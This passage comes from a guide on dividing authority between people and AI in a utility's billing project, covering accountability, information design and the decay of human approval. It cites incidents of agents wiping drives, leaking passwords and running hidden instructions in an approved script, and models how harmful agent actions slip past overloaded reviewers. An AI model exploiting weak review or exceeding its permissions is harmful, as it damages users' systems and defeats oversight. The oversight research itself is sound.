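where pₐ is the AI's chance of being right, p_w is hers, and φ is the chance that she notices an error when there is one. In one of their examples, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Delegating then gives better results than working by hand only if she catches at least 38% of the AI's errors.

She may delegate even if she catches fewer, because she weighs her effort against her own loss from a failure, which is usually much smaller than the organisation's. In the model, she delegates because it is best for her, not out of laziness or misplaced trust.

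In this way, a better AI can make the work worse. Suppose an analyst on the billing project checks suppliers' references by hand and gets 90% right. Each check takes effort she values at £30, and each mistake causes her trouble she values at £200. She is poor at spotting the AI's errors, so checking its output isn't worth her while. If the AI is right 70% of the time, delegating saves her £30 but makes a mistake 20 percentage points more likely, at an expected cost of £40, so she continues by hand. When a new version is right 80% of the time, that expected cost falls to £20, so she delegates everything. Accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, and if a mistake costs the utility £2,000, its expected loss rises by £200 per reference.

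The change is also abrupt in the basic model, where a worker either delegates or doesn't. A small improvement in the AI or a small difference in ability can move her from careful manual work to unchecked delegation. The change is more gradual when Huang and colleagues add a downside that grows as she delegates more.

In the model, paying workers for checks that the organisation can observe leads more of them to check, so the AI lowers quality in fewer cases. The organisation can also raise workers' stake in the outcome. If a mistake cost the analyst £400 instead of £200, delegating would again cost her more than it saved, and she would return to checking references by hand.

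All this is theory. Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model using data from one clinician who read 38 cases. With AI, the clinician took 117 seconds per case instead of 173 and got 15 cases completely right instead of 17. This fits the theory, but a difference of two cases is too small to test it, and they don't present it as a test.

### Why each delegated decision needs a name

Making someone answerable for a decision raises their stake in it. An AI system has no such stake, so if the billing agent orders from a supplier that then fails to deliver, a person has to explain the order to the board, find another supplier and change the rule that allowed the order. Unless the project has named that person beforehand, the engineer may assume the manager is watching the agent, while the manager assumes the finance specialist is.

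Naming someone as responsible can do harm, however, if that person has little control over the outcome. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on such a person. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, the nearest human operator in a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

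Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline. The operators took most of the blame, even though the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and the designers had left the operators without the information they needed. She finds the same pattern after the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people.

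Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse. A few famous accidents can't show how often the wrong person is blamed, but a project can easily create the same conditions. A manager who approves 40 orders a month from a one-line summary has her name on every order but little control over any of them, especially once approving becomes a habit.

Holding people responsible only for what they really control would be fairer, but it could leave nobody with the duty to fix a problem. Whoever wrote the agent's ordering rule would answer for the rule, and whoever chose its data would answer for the data. Control over an AI system is often spread among a vendor, an IT department, a manager and a sponsor, each of whom can blame the others, so the board might find that six people were each slightly responsible.

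A project can avoid most of this difficulty by separating the duty to answer for a decision from blame for it. For each class of decision, one named person answers to the organisation by explaining what happened and putting it right. Blame, and any effect on someone's pay or career, depends on what each person could have known and changed. The named person must be able to see the relevant information, change the agent's limits and stop the agent. If she can't, the project should give her those powers or name someone who has them.

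### What authority workers accept from an agent

People also have to accept the arrangement, and the best recent evidence on this comes from software work. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (September 2026), Qadri, Denton and colleagues studied an AI agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company had added to their chats and shared documents. The agent could file bug reports, schedule meetings and send people private messages without being asked. They interviewed 17 users from 11 teams.

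The work that users readily gave the agent was mostly administrative. Some also welcomed reminders, and one was glad when the agent pointed out that their work had drifted from the team's plan. Users were much more resistant to an agent that directed or judged people. One participant thought that feedback on performance should come only from a manager, and another said that people disliked being "babysat". A third wanted people to keep making the decisions because that is what the company pays them for. But one manager thought an agent might usefully criticise a manager's behaviour when no one in the team dared to.

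Several participants wanted the agent to earn its freedom through easy tasks, as a new employee would. Instead, it started with a great deal of freedom, and its mistakes took up people's attention. For example, it tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. Some people stopped trusting it early and ignored it from then on.

Qadri and colleagues conclude that organisations need clear chains of responsibility for what an agent does. One participant compared the agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. Another noticed that when the agent replied to a request for help without solving the problem, colleagues assumed someone was dealing with it and stayed silent.

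Eleven of the 17 participants were software engineers, and four had used the agent for only a week. The agent's developers co-wrote the paper, although a separate group of researchers ran and analysed the interviews. The study can't show how common each reaction is, and staff at a utility may react differently. Still, it suggests that the testers will accept the billing agent's task assignments more readily if they know that their team leader wrote the rules and can change an assignment when they object.

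### Choosing a supplier

The billing project needs to hire a company to clean up old customer records before the transfer, which will cost about £40,000. Three companies that the utility has never used submit bids. The agent can compare prices, published accounts and delivery dates, but it has no record of how any of the bidders works. The manager can talk to their previous customers. In the model's terms, E is low and her effort is valuable, so she should have the final say.

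The agent can, however, place repeat orders under £2,000 itself, within set limits. It has the price and delivery history, E is high, and the manager's phone calls would add little.

Nobody can measure α and β precisely, but the utility can use the model to check whether the manager's research is worth its cost. Suppose the best of the three suppliers is worth £10,000 more to the project than leaving the records as they are. At E = 0.3, human authority was better by 0.069, or £690 here. That pays for about eleven and a half hours of her time at £60 an hour. If keeping the final say means another week of research, she should do less or let the agent choose.

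| Decision | Who has the final say | Who answers for it | What that person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a new supplier | Project manager | Project manager | See every bid, reject them all, delay the order |
| Place a repeat order under £2,000 | Agent, within limits | Project manager | Change the limits, stop the agent |
| Choose the agent's data on suppliers | Head of procurement | Head of procurement | Correct or replace the data |
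| Let the agent place orders at all | Sponsor | Sponsor | Withdraw the permission |

For repeat orders, the manager answers for the limits and for how the agent performs within them, since she can't examine each of the 420 orders. The finance specialist still monitors prices and totals, so that the manager isn't the only judge of her own rules. Only the manager may change the agent's ordering instructions. Otherwise an engineer in a hurry could tell the agent to favour whichever supplier delivers fastest, and the manager would have to answer for orders she had never agreed to.

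Suppose the manager chooses the cheapest of the three bidders, partly because the agent reports that the bidder's finances are sound, and the company goes bankrupt two months later. The agent had used old accounts because its data service had stopped updating the previous year. The manager has to explain this to the board and find another company. If the agent's report gave the date of the accounts and she overlooked it, she is partly at fault. If the report gave no date and she had no way to check, the fault lies mainly with the head of procurement, who chose the data service and could have replaced it.

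## Choose what information managers see and what the AI sees

The head of procurement chose the data service that made the bankrupt supplier's finances look sound, but did not choose the supplier. Whoever selects the information for a decision has part of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over it, even without any right to decide. After settling who decides, a project therefore also has to choose what the manager sees, when and in what form, and what the AI sees.

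Often someone has already made these choices without realizing they were choices. If the billing project's change-request screen shows the AI's estimate above the request, probably because a designer at the vendor put it there, the manager reads the estimate before she knows what the customer wants.

### A recommendation or only the evidence

An AI system can recommend that a manager approve a request, or it can present the evidence and leave the conclusion to her. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tested both approaches on 290 people in Britain. Participants looked at 16 words, some of them misleading, and judged whether a given theme was present. One group had no AI. Three groups received a recommendation, one on its own, one with an explanation, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.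 The AI was right 70% of the time.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. However, all three groups that saw a recommendation accepted a theme on weaker evidence than people working alone did, and their standard fell most when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who saw only the evidence kept roughly the same standard as people without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation. Participants who knew more about the task were just as likely to lower their standard.

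A lower standard for answering yes could do little harm in a puzzle where both mistakes count the same, because people working alone leaned towards no. It could do more harm with change requests, because a wrong approval costs the billing project £40,000 and a wrong refusal costs £5,000. If ten of the manager's mistakes changed from wrong refusals to wrong approvals, her accuracy would stay the same but the project would lose another £350,000.

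Showing managers the evidence alone is therefore worth considering for expensive requests. If it lengthened a ten-minute review by the same proportion as it lengthened the puzzles, using it for all 60 requests a month would add about seven hours, which is probably too much for minor changes. Word puzzles are also very different from project work, so the utility should measure for itself the extra time and the mix of mistakes.

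The puzzles had only two possible answers, so they can't show whether a manager does better with one option or several. The billing project's board had reason to want several in month eight, because it could not choose an option that the report had left out. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) examines a format that adds a second option. The AI explains its choice by comparing it with another answer, ideally the one the person would have picked. The researchers expected people to learn more from this than from a one-sided explanation, without becoming less accurate. If most board members expect to postpone the launch, a board paper could similarly explain why hiring contractors is better than postponing.

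### Before or after the manager's own judgement

The timing of advice also matters. Doctors have long used checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt quick judgements. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried similar interruptions with AI advice. They showed 199 people online pictures of meals and asked them to identify and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

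Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to think first: they either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

| Correct ingredient identified | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

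Making people think first more than tripled their accuracy when the AI was wrong, although they still did much worse than people who never saw its advice. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests they also rejected some good advice. The three methods did not differ significantly from one another.

Users found the interrupted versions more complex. They also rated them slightly lower on trust and preference, but those differences could be due to chance. Participants who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a satisfaction survey would be a poor way for the utility to choose a screen design.

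People who answer first can also stick to their answer too often. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 315 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning before seeing an AI's answer. The advice raised their accuracy from 61% to 82%. But people paired with GPT-4o were right 85% of the time, while GPT-4o alone was right 88%. When they disagreed with it, they followed it in about 70% of cases. A simulated rule that weighed each person's stated confidence against the AI's record followed it in 92% and was right 2.6 percentage points more often.

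The same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than people paired with a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. Those people could read the model's reasoning and reject it when it was poor, which the rule could not do. Both models date from 2024. The comparison suggests asking the manager for her own answer first when she can recognise bad advice. When the AI is much better than she is, it should probably decide instead.

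For larger change requests, the billing project's manager could record "approve", "refuse" or "unsure", with one reason, before the estimate appears. This takes less than a minute and leaves a record of every disagreement, which the utility can later use to check whether the manager or the estimate was right.

It is less clear whether to show the AI's confidence. In the meals experiment, telling people when the AI was unsure made no significant difference to their performance. In the fact-checking experiment, three levels of confidence worked as well as exact probabilities. But without any measure of confidence, a manager who sees only "approve" from a system she treats as a black box, the situation *Learning from an Unknown DGP* was designed to study, has to guess how strong the advice is. Showing her one of three confidence levels, with the past success rate for that level, would avoid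 this problem.

### Learning when to show advice

A project can also show advice only where it helps. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of information for a case as the person's expected error rate without the advice minus the rate with it. If managers get 30% of one kind of request wrong on their own and 26% wrong with the AI's estimate, the value is four percentage points. If they get 33% wrong with the estimate, the value is minus three points and the system should hide it. If there is a limit on how often the system may show advice, it should start with the highest-value cases.

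The value of showing advice in each case was estimated from decisions that different people had made on the same cases with and without it. For spotting fraudulent emails, people were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% when they always had it. Showing advice on at most 30% of emails, those where its estimated value was highest, raised accuracy to about 81%. Choosing the cases a model was least certain about worked less well, because advice doesn't necessarily help with hard cases.

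Two further studies with 545 people compared this method with letting people request advice themselves. People classified blurred images more accurately with this method (80% against 77%), but there was no significant difference for emails. People followed email advice 96% of the time when they had requested it and 85% when it appeared without a request. A manager may likewise give less weight to a warning she didn't ask for.

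The utility could apply the method to its 600 old change requests if some managers judge each one with the AI's estimate and others judge it without. The method only determines whether to show a block of information, so a board still needs someone to decide what the block contains.

In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) analyse which information to show a person who learns from experience. In their example, an AI picks which of three medical tests a doctor sees. The tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in predicting the illness, but the doctor believes the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Hiding a test adds the square of its true weight to her expected error, while showing it adds the square of the difference between its true weight and the weight she believes it has.

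Hiding the first test adds an error of 0.3² = 0.09, and showing it adds (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25. If the AI's only goal is to minimize error for today's patient, it should therefore hide this test, even though it is the most informative. Showing the other two gives a total error of 0.0925, compared with 0.2525 for showing all three. But suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. Her error for each later patient is then zero if she sees all three tests and 0.09 if she never sees the first. Over three patients, the total error is 0.2525 if the AI shows everything and 0.2725 if it hides the first test.

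Noti and colleagues assume that the pieces of information are unrelated, in which case the AI can do as well as possible by showing the same set every time. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) drops this assumption. When the pieces are related, an AI that doesn't vary what it shows enough at the start can do arbitrarily worse than one that does, because people never learn what the unseen pieces mean.

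Both results are theoretical, and a board learns more slowly than the doctor in the example, but the results are still relevant to dashboard design. The billing project's board might understand "percentage of budget spent" but misread "rate at which testers find new faults", which is a better guide to whether the system is ready. Showing the second measure from month two gives the board most of the project to learn how to read it, whereas adding it in month twelve could make the decision to go live worse.

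### Counting the same report twice

More information can also mislead a manager if it repeats what she already knows. Suppose she starts with even odds that the transfer of customer records will finish on time, and a source that is right 80% of the time predicts that it will. Her odds are now 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%.

If a second, independent source of the same quality agrees, the odds become 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, which is a probability of 16/17, or 94%. But if the second source merely repeats the first, the probability is still 80%.

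Correlation neglect is the radiologists' mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent. A manager who counts the supplier's progress report and an AI forecast based on it as two signals will be 94% sure of an on-time finish instead of 80%. If a late finish would cost £50,000, she will put the expected loss at about £2,900 instead of £10,000, and turn down a £5,000 inspection that would prevent the delay.

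A person's evidence and the AI's often overlap only in part. Kong and colleagues use λ for the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. In their model, when both sources are equally informative, the person should multiply each source's log odds by 1/(1 + λ) before adding them. The two 80% signals then give combined odds of 16 raised to the power 1/(1 + λ), which is a probability of 94% with no overlap, 86% with half, and 80% with complete overlap.

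*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that advice does harm when the loss from combining it badly with one's own evidence exceeds the value of the new information. Seeing more information never hurts a perfectly rational person, but it can hurt someone who counts the same evidence twice. In Kong and colleagues' version, a person who ignores overlap and otherwise trusts the AI fully can do worse with a weak AI's advice than without it if she already has more than half of the AI's evidence. At an overlap of 90%, the advice helps only if the AI's evidence is at least 80% as informative as her own. Once the AI's evidence is about 7% more informative than hers, the AI should decide alone.

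Their data are less worrying than the theory. Participants gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and the results rule out that they completely ignored the overlap between their information and the AI's. That overlap was also low, at an estimated 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so double-counting could do little damage. Overlap may be much higher in a project, where the manager and the AI often read the same few reports.

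The simplest precaution is to list the sources and dates behind every forecast, so that the manager can see which evidence she has already considered. A better one is to give the AI evidence that she doesn't have. If she relies on the supplier's report, the AI could base its forecast on how long rehearsals of the transfer took.

### What the AI lacks and what it should not get

An AI system that has read every project document still lacks much of what matters in a project, because people never recorded it. The tester who understands the old tariff table has tacit knowledge, which people use without having written it down and may struggle to explain. Two directors may oppose the launch for reasons they would never put in an email. The sponsor may have promised the regulator by phone that no household's bill will change before April.

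Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, a position paper from ETH Zurich, argue that an organisation should decide how much authority to give AI partly by checking what knowledge is available to it. They distinguish five types:

- **historical**: what happened, such as past orders and delays
- **semantic**: what things are, such as which accounts count as business customers
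- **predictive**: what will probably happen
- **procedural**: how to do a task
- **normative**: what the rules and commitments allow

They combine this with four features of the problem: whether it is routine, how serious the consequences are, how clear the goal is, and how limited the possible solutions are. Inspecting painted car parts is routine, with a clear goal, two possible answers and thousands of past examples, so AI can do it. Choosing a site for a new factory is rare, has serious consequences and draws on scattered knowledge, so AI might screen locations while people decide.

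The paper has no data on whether this works, but its types make a useful checklist. The billing agent has most of what it needs for repeat orders, but it lacks normative knowledge for choosing a launch date because nobody recorded the promise to the regulator. The utility can either write the promise down where the AI will find it or have someone who knows about it choose the date.

Marx and colleagues also want an AI system to hand authority back when it detects that it is missing relevant information. This should work for visible gaps, such as a supplier with no history. It can't work for the sponsor's phone call, because nothing in the data would suggest that the call took place. People have to look for gaps like this one themselves, for example by asking the sponsor and each team leader once a month what they have promised that isn't in the files.

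Giving the AI access to everything would create other problems. Letting a forecasting tool read personnel files could turn it into a system that evaluates workers, which would bring legal duties. An AI that can read rival bids and write to suppliers might reveal one company's price while asking another for a discount.

Access should therefore depend on the decision. For each decision, the utility can ask whether a competent person would need a given document to decide well, and what harm would follow if the AI repeated the document's contents to the wrong person. The utility can then set software permissions to match the answers.

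| Decision | What the AI sees | What it does not get | What a person adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a repeat order | Prices, stock, delivery history, limits | Rival bids, staff records | Which orders the launch depends on |
| Compare new suppliers | All bids after the deadline, dated accounts | Any means of contacting bidders | References from earlier customers |
| Forecast the transfer date | Task durations, rehearsal results | Names and records of individual staff | Doubts the supplier raised by phone |
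| Draft a gate paper | Test log, risk register, change log | Personnel files | Promises to the regulator, directors' concerns |

A person can often share the consequence of a confidential fact without revealing the fact itself. For example, if a tester is about to take medical leave, the manager can add three weeks to the tariff work without saying why.

### Fit the agent to the orders it will handle

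Withholding information from an AI does less harm if the person working with it can recognise the cases where that information matters. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) show why in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, which studies a person who either decides a case herself or hands it to an AI without reviewing its choice. Each can distinguish only some of the cases, and the best design for the AI depends on which ones the person can distinguish.

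Their numerical example fits purchasing well if the numbers stand for how many days early to order. The manager knows only which of four kinds of order is being placed, and the agent knows only which of four states the market is in.

| Best number of days | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office equipment | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Software licences | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
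| Launch equipment | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Test equipment | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

An agent designed for all orders would use the column averages of 14, 12, 40 and 10 days. The answer for launch equipment is always 40, so the manager can order it perfectly herself and gives the agent only the other three kinds. The average squared error across all orders is then 54.5.

But the agent still orders office equipment too early because launch equipment raised its averages. If the designer leaves launch equipment out, the agent uses about 5, 3, 40 and 0 days, and the error falls to 5.3. This second agent would do worse than the first if it handled every order alone, with an error of about 268 compared with 202, so a designer who tested the agents without the manager would choose the wrong one for her.

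The result assumes that the manager knows which kinds of order the agent handles better than she does, and that the designer knows what both of them can see. Greenwood and colleagues also prove that finding the best design is computationally very hard in general. The billing project can still use the idea by removing launch orders from the agent's work and from the records used to configure and test it, so that the agent doesn't need the confidential launch plan.

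### When the summary omits the warning

Control over information can do the most damage in AI-written summaries. Suppose that in month twelve the billing project's AI system condenses 140 test log entries into half a page for the board. It correctly reports that 98% of 2,000 test bills were right. But 38 of the 40 wrong bills were on one old tariff, which has 60,000 customers. The team had tested only 50 bills on that tariff, so about three quarters of them were wrong. A tester recorded this in the log, but the AI system leaves it out of the summary because it was told to give overall results.

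Nobody has lied, and the board has no reason to ask about tariffs. Whoever wrote the AI's instructions has influenced a decision worth millions without sitting on the board. The manager and the independent reviewer may also get their information from the same AI system. The board, the manager and the reviewer would then all miss the same warning, and feel reassured because they agree.

One remedy is to give board members access to the raw data. Every figure in a board paper should link to the entries behind it, and they should be able to search the log without asking the manager. Access alone won't be enough, since a member who opens ten of the 140 entries at random has only a 7% chance of finding a particular one. Access works better with a standard query, such as one that returns the failure rate for each tariff.

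The board also needs a second reporting line. The leader of the test team could send the board a statement of up to 100 words that neither the manager nor the AI may edit. She should write it from the log, because a statement based on the AI's summary would only repeat that summary. Some of her warnings will turn out to be trivial, but the board can read 100 words quickly. The manager should be able to reply to the statement.

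Finally, each paper should state what it leaves out. If the AI decides which omissions are important enough to list, it uses the same judgement that led it to omit them, so the utility should set fixed rules instead. For example, the paper must mention every unresolved fault that affects more than 1,000 customers, every risk dropped since the last paper and every option that anyone proposed. The AI can apply the rules, and a named person should check the result. The case for all three remedies is based on how the failure happens, not on experiments with project boards, so the utility should check whether they reveal warnings that the summaries missed.

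### A one-page gate paper

The paper for the decision to go live could look like this.

| Item | Content | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to launch the new billing system next month | Manager |
| Options | A: launch for everyone. B: launch for everyone except customers on the old tariff, and keep the old system for them for six weeks (£45,000). C: postpone for six weeks (£180,000). D: stop the project. | AI drafts, manager edits |
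| Evidence for launching | 1,960 of 2,000 test bills correct; two transfer rehearsals took 31 and 34 hours, with 48 available | AI, with links to the log |
| Evidence against | 38 of 50 test bills on the old tariff wrong; 60,000 customers affected; possible overcharging of £72,000 a month | AI, with links to the log |
| Forecast | Medium confidence that the transfer will finish on time; 14 of 20 earlier forecasts at this level were right | AI |
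| Shared sources | The manager also expects it to finish on time, but both views rely on the supplier's latest report and count as one | Manager |
| Missing from the AI's data | The sponsor told the regulator that no household's bill would change before April | Sponsor |
| Left out | 62 of 70 risks, none of them dropped since the last paper; one proposal, to hire contractors, because they could not start in time | AI applies the rules, finance specialist checks |
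| Direct statement | "I would not move customers on the old tariff until we have retested it." | Leader of the test team, unedited |

The page contains no recommendation. Each board member reads it and records a provisional choice before the manager circulates her recommendation. If she recommends option A because 98% of the bills were correct, the members already know which bills were wrong and can ask why she would include the 60,000 customers on that tariff.

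## Keep human approval from becoming a formality

Even with that page in front of them, the billing project's board members could approve the launch in two minutes because the manager's proposals have always been sound. The manager could approve the agent's purchase orders the same way. Approval protects a project only if the approver would notice a bad proposal and stop it.

### What a reviewer needs

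Oversight is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. She must also be able to refuse without suffering for it. For a purchase order in the billing project, this means:

- **Information**: she sees what the agent wants to buy, from whom and why, and can open the records behind the order.
- **Competence**: she knows enough about the goods and the suppliers to recognise a bad order.
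- **Time**: she has the minutes that a proper check takes, for every order she signs.
- **Authority**: she can refuse or change the order, or stop the agent, without asking anyone.
- **No penalty for refusing**: a justified refusal doesn't count against her targets, her bonus or her standing with colleagues.

Rules on oversight tend to cover only part of this list. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Seven of them require human involvement to be "meaningful". None defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh other relevant information. Article 14 of the EU AI Act likewise requires that people be able to understand and stop a system, but it doesn't guarantee them the time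 to do so.

Time and penalties are easy to overlook because neither appears on an approval screen. If the manager's bonus depends on launching by April, any refusal that delays the launch past that deadline costs her the bonus.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green mainly objects that the rules assume an ability most people don't have. He explains that automation bias leads people to fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or to follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. People who do overrule an algorithm often make things worse. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased the number detained.

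He therefore also objects that a rule people cannot follow still makes the algorithm look safe, so a government may adopt a faulty system that it would otherwise have rejected. The law then supports the moral crumple zone described earlier, because the vendor and the agency can blame the official who approved the output.

The problem in these cases may be how review was designed rather than review itself. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) take roughly this position in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that current agents interrupt people with repeated requests, bury the relevant facts in long logs, and leave reviewers to stay alert unaided. Green's evidence includes an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In the experiment with pictures of meals, making people think first also protected them from some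 of the AI's mistakes.

But many other mistakes got through, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test the remedies they propose. So the reply is only half convincing. Better design can improve review, but nobody should assume that a particular design has improved it enough.

Green would keep human oversight, but he wants public agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before they use the algorithm. A project can do this on a small scale. Before the billing agent starts, the manager would show the board why the agent suits repeat orders and how often its reviewers catch a bad order.

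### Software reviewers approve more and comment less

The best field evidence on how people approve AI work comes from software development. Developers submit a change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague can approve, comment on or send back before the change is added. AI agents now submit pull requests too, and the records show how people handle these requests over time.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The table compares the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth.

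| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between these extremes, but by only 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%, between the first and second halves of each person's reviews. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

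*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target to double the number of accepted changes per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests as before.

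The share of changes that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share they commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share covered by AI review tools rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and most of the extra work became approvals without comment.

### How developers answer an agent's requests

An agent may also ask for permission while it works, for instance to delete a file or run a command. This is closer to approving a purchase order, because the approver is deciding on an action and may not see its effects until later.

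Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they checked more closely when a request would let an agent change or delete something or gain wider access.

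Reviewing an agent's output carefully doesn't seem to make people more careful about approving its actions. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

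Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who hadn't (70% against 43%). The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. However, developers who inspected the differences between the old and new code were more careful about four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. The survey can't show that inspecting differences makes people more careful, but it gives a project more reason to improve what reviewers see than to send them another warning about risk.

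Both studies rely on volunteers describing their own habits, and people probably overstate their diligence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed 290 public reports, published between February 2024 and March 2026, of agents misusing files in ways that had caused harm or could have. Some agents had wiped whole drives or leaked passwords.

Weak human review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of them, users had let the agent proceed without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the user couldn't tell from the request what would happen. Some cases belong to both groups. One user was asked to approve a routine-looking setup script, but approving it also allowed any instructions hidden inside. Nobody reports the sessions in which approval worked, so these figures show how review fails but not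 how often.

### Has the AI simply improved?

Approvals may have risen because the agents' work improved. All four agents that Yu and colleagues compared received updates in 2025, but the researchers had no measure of code quality. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures showed no sudden drop in quality from thinner review, but they would miss hidden faults and code that is hard to maintain.

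One of Yu and colleagues' arguments against this explanation is that reviewers on the same projects became less approving of human code over the same period. That rules out general leniency, but it would also happen if agents improved and people didn't. A better argument is that approvals rose with each reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the calendar date. If better agents were the cause, newcomers in July should have been more approving than newcomers in January. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate cleanly.

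They also treat the fall in comments as a sign of habituation, the tendency to respond less to something the more often one meets it. They argue that a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agent would have approved more but checked just as deeply. This isn't convincing, since someone with good reason to trust an agent should check less, and better code leaves less to comment on.

Workload is another possible cause. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found that human comments per thousand lines fell for both human-written and AI-written code. AI-written changes also received less human review, typically by 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the figures by contributor removed that gap. Reviewers therefore seem to have had less attention to give to both kinds of code.

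Results from other studies are more mixed. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the accepted changes that people had made with AI drew no review or comment from anyone else. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, although developers accepted them faster. The attention an agent's work receives evidently depends on the agent, the task and the project.

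The most cautious reading is that reviewers often check the AI's work less carefully as its volume grows and they get used to it, whether or not the work has improved. This may do no harm for a long time. But once reviewers approve by habit, their approvals are no longer evidence that the AI is doing well, so a later decline could go unnoticed.

For a project, these findings apply best to frequent, similar decisions, such as change requests and purchase orders. A board that meets monthly and approves one launch has far fewer chances to get used to approving an agent's requests, though it may well get used to trusting the manager. Software teams also have automatic tests and can usually reverse a change within minutes. A project can't reverse a supplier payment or a batch of wrong bills that quickly, so the stable quality at the company in He and colleagues' study doesn't guarantee that a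 project could review as lightly.

### Attention as a limited supply

If a reviewer's attention is limited, sending her more requests can let more harm through. In a simple model from *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), a reviewer catches every harmful request until she reaches her capacity. After that, her chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further request, until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, she has a 60% chance of catching a harmful request that arrives 45th, and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

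Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a software agent might take, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. An AI system scored the risk of each action, and any action above a chosen score went to the simulated reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send her | Harmful actions that get through at that share | Harmful actions that get through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
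| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

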